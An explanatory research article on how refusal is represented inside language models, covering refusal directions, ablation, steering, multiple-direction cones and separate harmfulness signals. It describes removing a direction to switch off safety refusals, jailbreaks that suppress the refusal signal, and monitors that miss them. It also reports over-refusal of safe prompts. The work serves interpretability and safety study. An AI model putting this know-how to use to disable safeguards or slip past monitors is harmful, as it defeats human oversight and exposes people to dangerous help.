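# At what level of description should a safety mechanism inside a neural network be identified?

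## Refusal, the parts of a language model, and levels of description

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse mostly so that they will not help with violence, fraud and other harm. For example, a model will answer "How to make a cake?" with a recipe but respond to "How to make a bomb?" with an apology and no instructions. The two questions differ by one word, and some mechanism inside the model turns that word into a different reply. Researchers have described this mechanism as a direction in the model's internal activity, as a set of connected parts, and as a tendency of the whole network. These descriptions are at different levels, meaning that they use different kinds of unit to describe the mechanism.

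Models sometimes refuse safe requests, and a good account of refusal has to cover these mistakes. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a safe question might ask how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, while an unsafe one asks how to "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to over-sensitivity to particular words. The problem still occurs in later work. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes an example of a safety-tuned model refusing the same Python question.

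### From a request to a reply

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for position i, leaving out some details, as two additions:

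x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention sublayer (Attn) moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each with its own weighting of the current and earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both heads and sublayers count as components. Since components only add to the stream, a researcher can ask how much each one contributed to the final vector. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

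Each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations (the vectors inside the network) over "How to make a" are identical in the cake and bomb questions. The questions differ only in the last word, and attention heads have to carry that difference forward to the position where the reply begins.

That place is usually a few tokens further on. Chat software wraps each request in a template, with markers that open and close the user's turn, followed by one that opens the assistant's turn. At the template tokens after the request, the model can use the whole request, and it produces the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens. Most researchers measure refusal at these tokens. Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction only at these positions, and in nine of their 13 models the best candidate came from the last one.

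Some evidence suggests that the template tokens matter to refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that leaving them out makes a model much less likely to refuse harmful instructions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant marker again partway through a reply and found that activations at the marker separated harmful from harmless cases far better than activations at the ordinary words around it. But Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used 40 pairs of prompts like the cake and bomb questions and located the strongest effect earlier, in the middle layers just after the harmful word, with a weaker one at the final position. Measuring at the end of the template is a sensible convention, but it doesn't establish where refusal happens.

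### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

Correlation alone cannot show which parts matter, so researchers intervene. They pause the computation at a chosen point, change some activations, and run the rest of the network as usual on the changed values. They may set an activation to zero or to its average (ablation), add a multiple of a fixed vector (steering), or remove only the part of the activation along a given direction (directional ablation).

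Activation patching is the most controlled of these techniques because the replacement activation comes from a real run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on one, and save its activations. They then run the model on the other prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved version, and see how the output changes. They repeat this for each layer, position or component of interest.

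The direction of copying determines what the experiment can show. If a researcher copies an activation from the bomb run into the cake run and the model then refuses to discuss cake, that activation was sufficient to produce refusal in this setting. If copying from the cake run into the bomb run stops the refusal, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If refusal requires two heads to be active together, copying either one into the cake run does nothing, but overwriting either one in the bomb run stops the refusal. If one active head is enough, copying either one into the cake run produces refusal, but overwriting only one in the bomb run does not stop it, because the other is still active. Transformers do contain such redundancy, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the effect of the one removed.

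Both words also depend on the choice of prompts. Patching between the cake run and the bomb run finds only components that respond differently to cakes and bombs. A component that responds to "how to make" behaves the same way in both runs, so the experiment misses it, no matter how much refusal depends on it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not whether the layer helps produce it. If changing the activations changes the behaviour, they can say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. They cannot yet say that this is *the* mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal.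 Joshi and colleagues count necessity among the harder claims, since it concerns what would have happened on a particular input with everything else held fixed. Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but on the stricter reading they found a very effective way to control it. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

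### How researchers score a refusal

All these experiments need a way of counting refusals, and the common ones disagree more than one would like.

The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use twelve, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count a reply as a refusal if any of them appears anywhere in it. This method sometimes flags replies that aren't refusals. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, their phrase matcher counted the reply as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". More often, the method misses refusals in unfamiliar wording. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard phrase list with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample. In *Beyond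 a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching caught 36% of refusals and a safety classifier caught 84%, on a set of only 50 responses. Joad and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, against 96.3% for a trained classifier.

The spread makes sense if phrase matching works only where a model consistently uses stock refusal phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models, which have had no instruction training, do not reliably use them. So a difference in phrase counts between two models may reflect only a difference in how they word refusals.

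A classifier for harmful content, such as Meta's Llama Guard, measures whether a reply contains anything dangerous, rather than whether it is a refusal. Arditi and colleagues give examples where the two scores differ. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, a model under intervention explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another model opened with a stock refusal and then supplied the harmful outline anyway. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, with written rules for such cases. A disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as compliance, and an answer without the usable specifics counts as refusal. A harm classifier also cannot detect false refusals, since an apology in answer to the cake question is safe.

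Refusal can be scored from logits without generating a reply. Let P be the total probability, at the first position of the reply, of the tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues take the log-odds, log P − log(1 − P), which is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. A simpler variant subtracts the logit of a compliant first token from that of a refusing one. Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit differences for exploratory work because they capture partial effects, whereas a yes-or-no score may credit the whole effect to the one component that happened to push the model past the threshold. But logit scores depend heavily on the first token or two. For Google's Gemma models, the list of refusal openings contains a single token, "I". Hu and colleagues, who scored the opening "I'm sorry", found patches that seemed to restore refusal but restored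 only "I'm", after which the model said it was happy. Logit differences can also rise when a patch damages the model.

### Three candidate descriptions

The most compact description of refusal is a direction, the vector obtained by subtracting the average activation over many harmless requests from the average over many harmful ones. On this account, how far an activation extends along that vector determines whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues report that removing the direction suppresses refusal, and adding it induces refusal, in all 13 of their models. They acknowledge that they do not know what the direction represents, which might be refusal, harm, danger, or something without a simple name. This description also leaves out how the direction becomes active and which later parts of the network respond to it.

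A circuit description fills in some of those steps by naming components and the connections between them. Some heads would detect the word "bomb", others would carry the result to the template tokens, and later ones would raise the logit of an apology. Arditi and colleagues gave a partial description of this kind for one small model, Qwen 1.8B, by identifying the eight heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request. When a string of characters that defeats refusal follows the request, their attention shifts to that string and their output along the direction drops. The two descriptions can be compatible, as they are here, because the direction is what the heads write.

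Refusal may instead be a distributed disposition, which is a stable tendency to refuse under certain conditions, with a physical basis spread across so many parts that no short list of them explains it. We can describe a disposition by its conditions and results, just as we can call a material flammable without naming a particular molecule. For example, Röttger and colleagues suggest that words like "killing" trigger refusal in Llama 2 whatever the context. This rule mentions no component, but it can be tested on new prompts. Showing that the physical basis is distributed requires separate evidence, because three attention heads could also implement a simple behavioural rule.

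### Prediction, intervention and guarantees

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition and propose judging decompositions by what they help people do. Three such uses matter for refusal.

Prediction means saying in advance what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. If we describe refusal as following a certain direction in the model's activations, then measuring the activations along that direction should let us predict whether the model will refuse a new kind of request, including when it will mistakenly refuse a harmless one.

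Intervention means changing the behaviour without changing much else. Any method that makes a model refuse everything will stop it helping with bombs, so the hard part is preserving its other behaviour. *PatchBench* (2026) measures unwanted refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. It separates refusals of prompts that share the harmful words from refusals of prompts that keep the sentence structure without the harmful intent. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a steering method called AlphaSteer caused little damage of the first kind but a lot of the second. An average over ordinary harmless prompts could easily hide this problem.

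A guarantee is a bound that holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a guarantee might state that the log-odds of refusal stay above zero for every request on a given list, followed by any ten tokens. A single exception would make it false. A finding that the model refused 99% of test prompts is only a measurement on a sample. Successful predictions and interventions do not provide a guarantee either, because they are also tested on samples.

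The choice of description affects people who run these models, for example when they monitor one with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations while it runs. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared a probe that reads a single layer at the last token with one that reads every layer at every token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first has 3,584 weights and the second 100,352. The smaller probe got close to its best performance with fewer labelled examples, but the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful. Whether it is better to look for a signal in one place or many therefore depends partly on how many labelled examples are available.

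It also matters which signal the monitor watches. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token cluster by whether the model will refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so a monitor on the refusal direction would miss them. On persuasion-based jailbreak prompts for the Qwen2 model, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

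An auditor has to decide whether to certify a model's behaviour, a direction in its activations, or a circuit. Llama 2 refused, at least in part, all 200 unsafe questions in *XSTest*, but Röttger and colleagues caution that doing well on their test does not establish a general strength. Arditi and colleagues weakened refusal in the same model family by removing one direction, so a clean record of behaviour is little evidence of how a copy will behave if somebody else can alter its activations. A certificate for the direction would have to bound its strength across all the inputs in scope. A certificate for a circuit would have to show that the listed attention heads produce refusal on those inputs, and that no route around them leads to compliance.

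## Experiments that add or remove one direction

The direction account of refusal comes mainly from experiments that Arditi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They worked with 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Steering with vectors was already an established technique. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) cites work from 2023 that had used it on several behaviours of Llama 2, including refusal. The new finding was that one direction was enough to steer refusal in all 13 models.

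### How the team found a direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer l and every template position i after the request. They then took the difference in means:

rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the average over the harmless ones. Taking the difference cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the template, and leaves whatever differs on average. Some of what remains may have nothing to do with refusal, because the harmful instructions also tend to differ from the harmless ones in subject and tone. A later replication on Qwen 1.8B used pairs of prompts that matched as closely as possible except in intent, and the resulting vectors worked about as well, so this problem was small in at least one case. But even perfect matching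 would not separate refusal from harmfulness, since the model refuses the harmful prompt in each pair and answers the harmless one.

An average can also hide a lot of variation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) analysed how the activations of Llama 2 7B differed within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The best-fitting direction clearly stood out, explaining 49% of the variance in these differences compared with about 5% for the next one, but about half of the variance lay outside it.

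The formula gives one candidate vector per layer and position, or 160 for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and five template tokens. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, measuring refusal by the log-odds of a refusal opening. They chose the vector whose removal lowered refusal most on the harmful set, provided that adding it induced refusal on the harmless set and removing it left the model's output probabilities on the harmless set almost unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector that close to the output may do little more than raise the probability of a word like "I", in which case removing it would only block the usual wording of a refusal. The selected vector came from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and from layer 14 in Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers.

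### The arithmetic of removal and addition

Directional ablation uses the vector scaled to length 1, written r̂. For any activation x, the dot product r̂·x measures how far x extends along the direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0). The dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the part of x along r̂ has length 3 and equals 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from x leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has nothing left along r̂ because 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. The second coordinate changes from 0 to −2.4 because r̂ runs across both coordinates, so removing it changes both. The part of x at right angles to r̂ stays the same.

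Steering adds a multiple of the vector instead:

x′ = x + αr

Adding two units of r̂ to the same activation gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises its part along the direction from 3 to 5. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so activations that differed along the direction still differ afterward, whereas ablation sets the part along the direction to zero in all of them.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe both operations as rotations. Many current models rescale an activation before each sublayer, so its length matters much less than where it points. In the example, x starts at an angle of about 53° to the direction, and ablation turns it to 90°. If we then restore its original length of 5, it becomes (4, −3). Ablation therefore corresponds to one fixed angle, and Vu and Nguyen tried other angles on Qwen2.5-7B by rotating its activations within a plane that contains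 the refusal direction. As the angle changed, the replies to one harmful request went from a plain refusal to a hedged half-answer, then to compliance, and finally to a condemnation of the request with an offer of safe help. A yes-or-no refusal score would miss some of these differences.

### The two tests

Arditi and colleagues tested removal on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position, including those in the model's reply. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%.

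For the addition test, they used 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added the vector at full length at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. Full length is a natural choice because adding r = μ − ν to an activation at the harmless average ν moves it exactly to the harmful average μ. With the vector added, the models refused requests they would normally answer.

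The two tests treat layers differently because a direction added at one layer stays in the residual stream for later layers to use, whereas a later layer can write back a direction that was removed earlier. One of the experimenters later explained online that they ablated everywhere for simplicity, so that the model could never represent the direction and any change in behaviour could be attributed to its absence.

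These results are strong as control experiments because they cover both removal and addition, and the test requests were not used to build or choose the vector. Researchers still describe such experiments differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses the same two operations to test whether a direction is relevant, "rather than to establish causal mediation". This more cautious wording suits the design, because ablating the direction at every layer and token puts the network in a state that it may never reach on its own.

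### One direction among how many?

Arditi and colleagues chose each vector because it worked. Results on held-out requests show that its effect was not a fluke of the selection, but they don't rule out that other vectors would also have worked. If five directions would have passed both tests, the procedure would have returned only the best one. Arditi and colleagues accept this and call their result an "existence proof". Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found other directions that also control refusal.

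The choice of vector matters in practice too. Wollschläger and colleagues report that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates have too many side effects to be useful. But Vu and Nguyen found a good vector without looking at behaviour. They took the candidate most similar to those from other layers, and it gave them control over refusal in models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the direction is a product of searching through many candidates for one with the right effect.

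The chosen difference-in-means vector also encodes more than refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated it in Gemma 2 2B, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common misconceptions, fell from 55.8 to 47.8. Ablating a vector that they had trained to avoid side effects lowered the score only to 51.4. If the difference-in-means vector encoded only refusal, the trained vector would have had little room to improve on it.

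### Zero is not the harmless level

Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, but Marshall and colleagues point out that zero does not necessarily mean "no refusal". Harmless activations have their own average level along the direction, which may be far from zero.

Suppose that in the worked example harmless activations average 1 along the direction. Ablation takes the activation from 3 down to 0, which overshoots. The corrected operation brings it down to 1 by adding one unit of r̂ back, which gives (3.2, −2.4) + (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6). In general, Marshall and colleagues compute

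x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂ + (r̂·ν) r̂ + αr

The component sits at the harmless average when α = 0 and at the harmful average when α = 1. In an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network, plain ablation reduced the output to nonsense, but ablation with the correction produced coherent text. So the damage from ablation may come from a bad reference point, and it does not by itself show that a model lacks a refusal direction.

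The same formula gives a sharper test of whether the component determines refusal. If it does, fixing the component at one value should produce the same refusal rate on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B the two rates came close, but only at about α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, which are beyond the two averages. At the averages, the type of prompt still made some difference. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be flawed or that ablation may not erase all the information. Either way, the component along this vector largely but not entirely determines refusal in that model.

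### The effect of the system prompt

The effect of removing the direction can depend on the system prompt, most clearly in Llama 2 7B. Arditi and colleagues tested the model on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. With the direction removed, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt and 22.6% when it had the default one, although the weights and the direction were the same. Across 12 different system prompts, the average was 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, so the wording of the prompt also matters a good deal.

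The default system prompt includes an instruction to be safe, and the model may still refuse by following it, through a mechanism that does not depend on the direction. Another possibility is that the system prompt shifts the activations, so that a vector computed under other conditions no longer fits them. The percentages do not distinguish between these explanations, and because they count harmful answers, the remaining 77.4% were not necessarily refusals. But they do show that the claim "removing this direction stops Llama 2 from refusing" is incomplete without the context. In some other models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction has worked well in any context researchers have tried. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that ablating the end-of-prompt direction in that model overturned only 4% of refusals.

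### Where in the network does the direction matter?

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, so their main test cannot locate the decision to refuse, but narrower interventions give some clues. Abbas and colleagues removed each layer's own direction at that layer alone in Llama 2 7B, and layer 14 consistently gave the largest effect. Marshall and colleagues intervened at a single layer in each of their ten models and controlled refusal to varying degrees. The best layer was usually near the middle, while a poor choice had no effect or produced nonsense. In a follow-up on Qwen 1.8B, one of the original researchers found that ablating at layers 14 to 17 worked about as well as ablating everywhere. Another researcher, working with other Qwen models, had to ablate at seven or more layers to match the full effect.

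These results point to a band of middle layers, but they only show where later parts of the network use the direction. The model may have detected the harmful request several layers earlier, in a form that this vector does not capture.

### Removing each layer's own direction

A 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B tested whether refusal depends on one layer by comparing three kinds of ablation on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The first removed layer 12's direction from all 32 layers, as in the original work. The second removed each layer's own direction from that layer. The third did the same at every layer except layer 12.

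| Ablation | Requests answered | Mean refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at all layers | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The write-up concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The results show only that intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary when one already intervenes at the other 31 layers. This is a much weaker claim, because refusal could still depend on layer 12.

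Skipping a layer changes so little because layers only add to the residual stream, which makes the difference in means at one layer equal to the difference at the layer before plus the average difference in what has just been added:

r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + (mean harmful output − mean harmless output)

Directions from neighbouring layers therefore overlap heavily unless a layer adds a lot. Vu and Nguyen found that directions are highly similar across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B where refusal is strong. Anything that the ablation at layer 12 leaves untouched will probably go through a very similar ablation at layer 13.

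A network with no redundancy could give the same results. If refusal depended on a single signal passed from layer to layer, ablating that signal at 31 layers would stop refusal as effectively as ablating it at all 32. If layer 12 held an independent copy of the signal that was sufficient for refusal, sparing that layer might have preserved some refusals. It preserved none that the test could detect, although the ablation at the next layer may have erased the copy before it could have any effect.

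The percentages are also too close to the ceiling to distinguish the methods. Hand inspection showed that the three apparent refusals remaining under each of the first two methods were false alarms from the phrase matcher, so both methods had eliminated refusal on this set. The refusal scores do differ. If they are natural log-odds, as in the original work, −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% for a refusal opening, and −0.98 to about 27%. The replication always took the most likely next token, so a 27% chance of refusing would usually not show up in the replies. Removing layer 12's direction everywhere suppressed refusal more thoroughly than removing 32 separate directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers contribute equally.

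*Refusal Structure Across Models*, a small study of the same model, reaches a different conclusion. Its directions from about layer 15 onward were nearly identical, but the most effective ones came from earlier layers. Ablating the direction from layer 9 gave a mean compliance score of 0.795 out of 1, compared with 0.300 for layer 12. Its author infers that the model decides early and then carries the decision forward. That is plausible, but the study removed each vector from the whole residual stream, so the ranking shows which layer supplies the best vector without showing where the model decides. The replication may have got a different result for layer 12 because it took its vectors from the marker that ends the user's turn, while this study took them from the final template token.

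A proper test of redundancy would block what one layer *adds* to the stream, leave everything else running, and check whether the model still refuses. It would then repeat this for other layers, one at a time and in combination. If the model still refused when any single layer's contribution was blocked, but stopped refusing when several were blocked together, that would be evidence of redundancy.

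## Experiments that compare several directions and learned features

The directions in the previous section come from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, but models also refuse requests for other reasons. For example, they decline to transcribe a recording they cannot hear, answer questions about their childhood, or follow instructions that are too incomplete. If one mechanism produces all these refusals, researchers should find much the same direction whichever kind of request they use.

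### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 11 categories of request from four public datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give. Four have little to do with safety: requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer. The eleventh category comes from *XSTest*. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

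The directions clearly differed between categories. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Crime and hate speech had nearly the same direction (0.92), while the directions for *XSTest* and for incomplete requests were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because fresh samples from a single category gave directions with cosines above 0.95.

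Subject matter does not fully explain it either. Each of the 11 categories covered many subjects, including politics and law. Joad and colleagues rewrote requests to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma with it. When they turned safety requests into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects of the expected kind, and two had none. The directions therefore seem to carry some information about the reason for refusing.

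### Steering with each direction

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the strength they report for Gemma, adding any one of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal.

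This evidence is weak because any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will give similar results. The directions differ more at lower strengths. At a strength of 30 instead of 100, benign refusals ranged from 38% with the direction for incomplete requests to 82% with the one for unqualified advice. Some of this gap arises because certain directions need a higher strength to have the same effect, so it is fairer to compare directions at the same rate of harmful refusals. Five directions reached exactly 98% at some tested strength, and their benign refusal rates at those strengths ranged from 65% to 88%. The trade-off is therefore similar across directions, but not identical. In Qwen, steering with the direction for incomplete requests failed outright, leaving both harmful and benign refusal rates at about 50%.

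Across directions, the wording of the refusals varied more than their number. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it already refused. With the direction for requests beyond its abilities, all the refusals cited what the model is or cannot do. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the prompt as unclear. With most safety directions, the refusals mentioned harm or illegality. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

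### How different directions can act as one control

A toy model shows how directions at right angles can have the same effect. Suppose later layers compute a score from the activation x, using fixed weights w, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold:

score = w·x

Adding α units of a direction r̂ raises the score by α(w·r̂). The refusal rate depends only on this increase, so this test can't measure anything else about the direction.

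Suppose a model refuses when the dot product of its activation with w = (1, 1) exceeds 3, and a harmless request gives the activation (0, 0). Adding 4 units along the first axis gives (4, 0), and adding 4 units along the second gives (0, 4). Both score 4, so the model refuses in both cases, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0. Another part of the network might use the difference between the coordinates to choose the wording, which would explain why the refusals read differently.

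In the same toy model, steering suggests one control, but removal shows that two directions contribute to it. Suppose a harmful request gives (4, 4), with a score of 8. Removing only the first axis leaves (0, 4), which scores 4, so the model still refuses. Removing only the second also leaves a score of 4, while removing both brings the score to 0. The results differ because an experimenter can add any amount of a direction but can remove only as much as the activation contains. Removal changes the score by −(r̂·x)(w·r̂), which may be small even for a vector that steers well.

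Steering is therefore a poor way to count mechanisms. In the toy model, steering far enough along any direction with a positive w·r̂ causes refusal, and half of all directions meet that condition. In a real model, a random direction usually has such a small effect that the output breaks down first, which is why random controls fail. Similar steering results also don't prove that there is one shared score, because two separate circuits that each produce refusals could give the same rates.

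### Removing the safety direction

The removal results suggest that, at least in Gemma, non-safety refusals depend on more than the safety direction. Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested the model on requests it had previously refused, 47 from each category. It still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four non-safety categories, compared with 0% to 15% in the safety categories. The direction does contribute to non-safety refusals, since removing it stopped more than half of them. In Llama and Qwen, non-safety refusal rates after removal ranged from 11% to 49%, but these figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had selected the requests using Gemma's refusals.

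A second set of removals complicates this account. Joad and colleagues removed each category's direction from Gemma separately and tested the model on the same 227 refused requests. Removing any one of these directions overturned at most 14.1% of the refusals, and removing the one from WildGuard, a general safety dataset, overturned 1.8%. But removing a direction from a differently filtered set of WildGuard prompts overturned 75.8%.

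Poor transfer between categories cannot fully explain the 1.8%, because the same vector overturned only 2.5% of refusals in the safety and content-policy group, to which it belongs. It was a bad vector for removal, even though it steered the model well. The choice of prompts within one dataset mattered more here than the choice of category, so the weak results for category directions are poor evidence that each category has its own mechanism.

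Joad and colleagues also argue for a shared core using directions that mix all 11 categories. They say in their summary that the mixture overturned 81.1% of Gemma's refusals. In their detailed results, that figure is the best of five draws of a mixture that also filtered prompts by form, and the plain mixture averaged 45.8%. A single direction can still overturn most of the refusals in the pool, which is good evidence for a large common component, but finding such a direction takes more care than they suggest in the summary.

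### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues set out to find several working directions in the same model. They trained vectors by gradient descent to meet two conditions. Adding more of the vector should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones alone. They then trained sets of N vectors b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, so that every mixture of the following form would also work:

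r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

These mixtures fill a region called a concept cone. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal vector could cancel the effect of another. With N = 2, the cone is a quarter of a plane and contains infinitely many directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried, testing 256 random vectors from each cone. As they added dimensions, the least effective vectors in a cone got much worse, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four didn't help.

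A single mechanism can produce a cone. In the toy model, which has only one score, any two vectors that each raise the score form a cone of vectors that raise it. The effects of removing vectors are harder to explain with a single mechanism. Suppose the harmful signal lies along one direction and later layers read that same direction. Removing a vector at angle θ to it removes a fraction cos²θ of the signal. For vectors at right angles to one another, these fractions add up to at most 1, so five such vectors can each account for at most a fifth of the signal on average. If removing any one of the five stops refusal, then either losing about a fifth of the signal is enough, or later layers amplify the loss, or the signal is not confined to one direction.

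### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

If two directions r and v are at right angles, removing the component along v from an activation leaves the component along r unchanged at the point of removal. But the next layer takes the altered activation as input, so its output along r may be different.

For example, say an activation is (3, 2), with v along the first axis and r along the second, and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. Normally the second coordinate becomes 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If we remove v first, the activation is (0, 2) and the second coordinate stays at 2. Removing v therefore reduces the next layer's component along r, even though v and r are perpendicular.

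Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in practice. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the network on 128 harmful requests. Removing either one reduced the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered.

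The researchers trained vectors to come close to this standard and found several that still controlled refusal better than random vectors did, although each new one was weaker than the last. Removing more of these vectors together from Gemma 2 2B stopped more refusals, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. The researchers also found input text that suppressed one of the trained vectors and often stopped refusal, so the model can reach such states without anyone editing its activations.

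This is the best evidence so far that refusal has separable contributions. It is less clear that these are what Wollschläger and colleagues call "multiple distinct mechanisms". They measured independence at the last token on harmful requests, so the directions could still contribute to a common decision later. They also trained all the vectors towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how different the vectors could be.

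### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two signals by function: a harmfulness signal at the last token of the request and a refusal signal at the last template token. In slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. Steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them.

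To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues infer that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction produces a refusal without changing that judgment.

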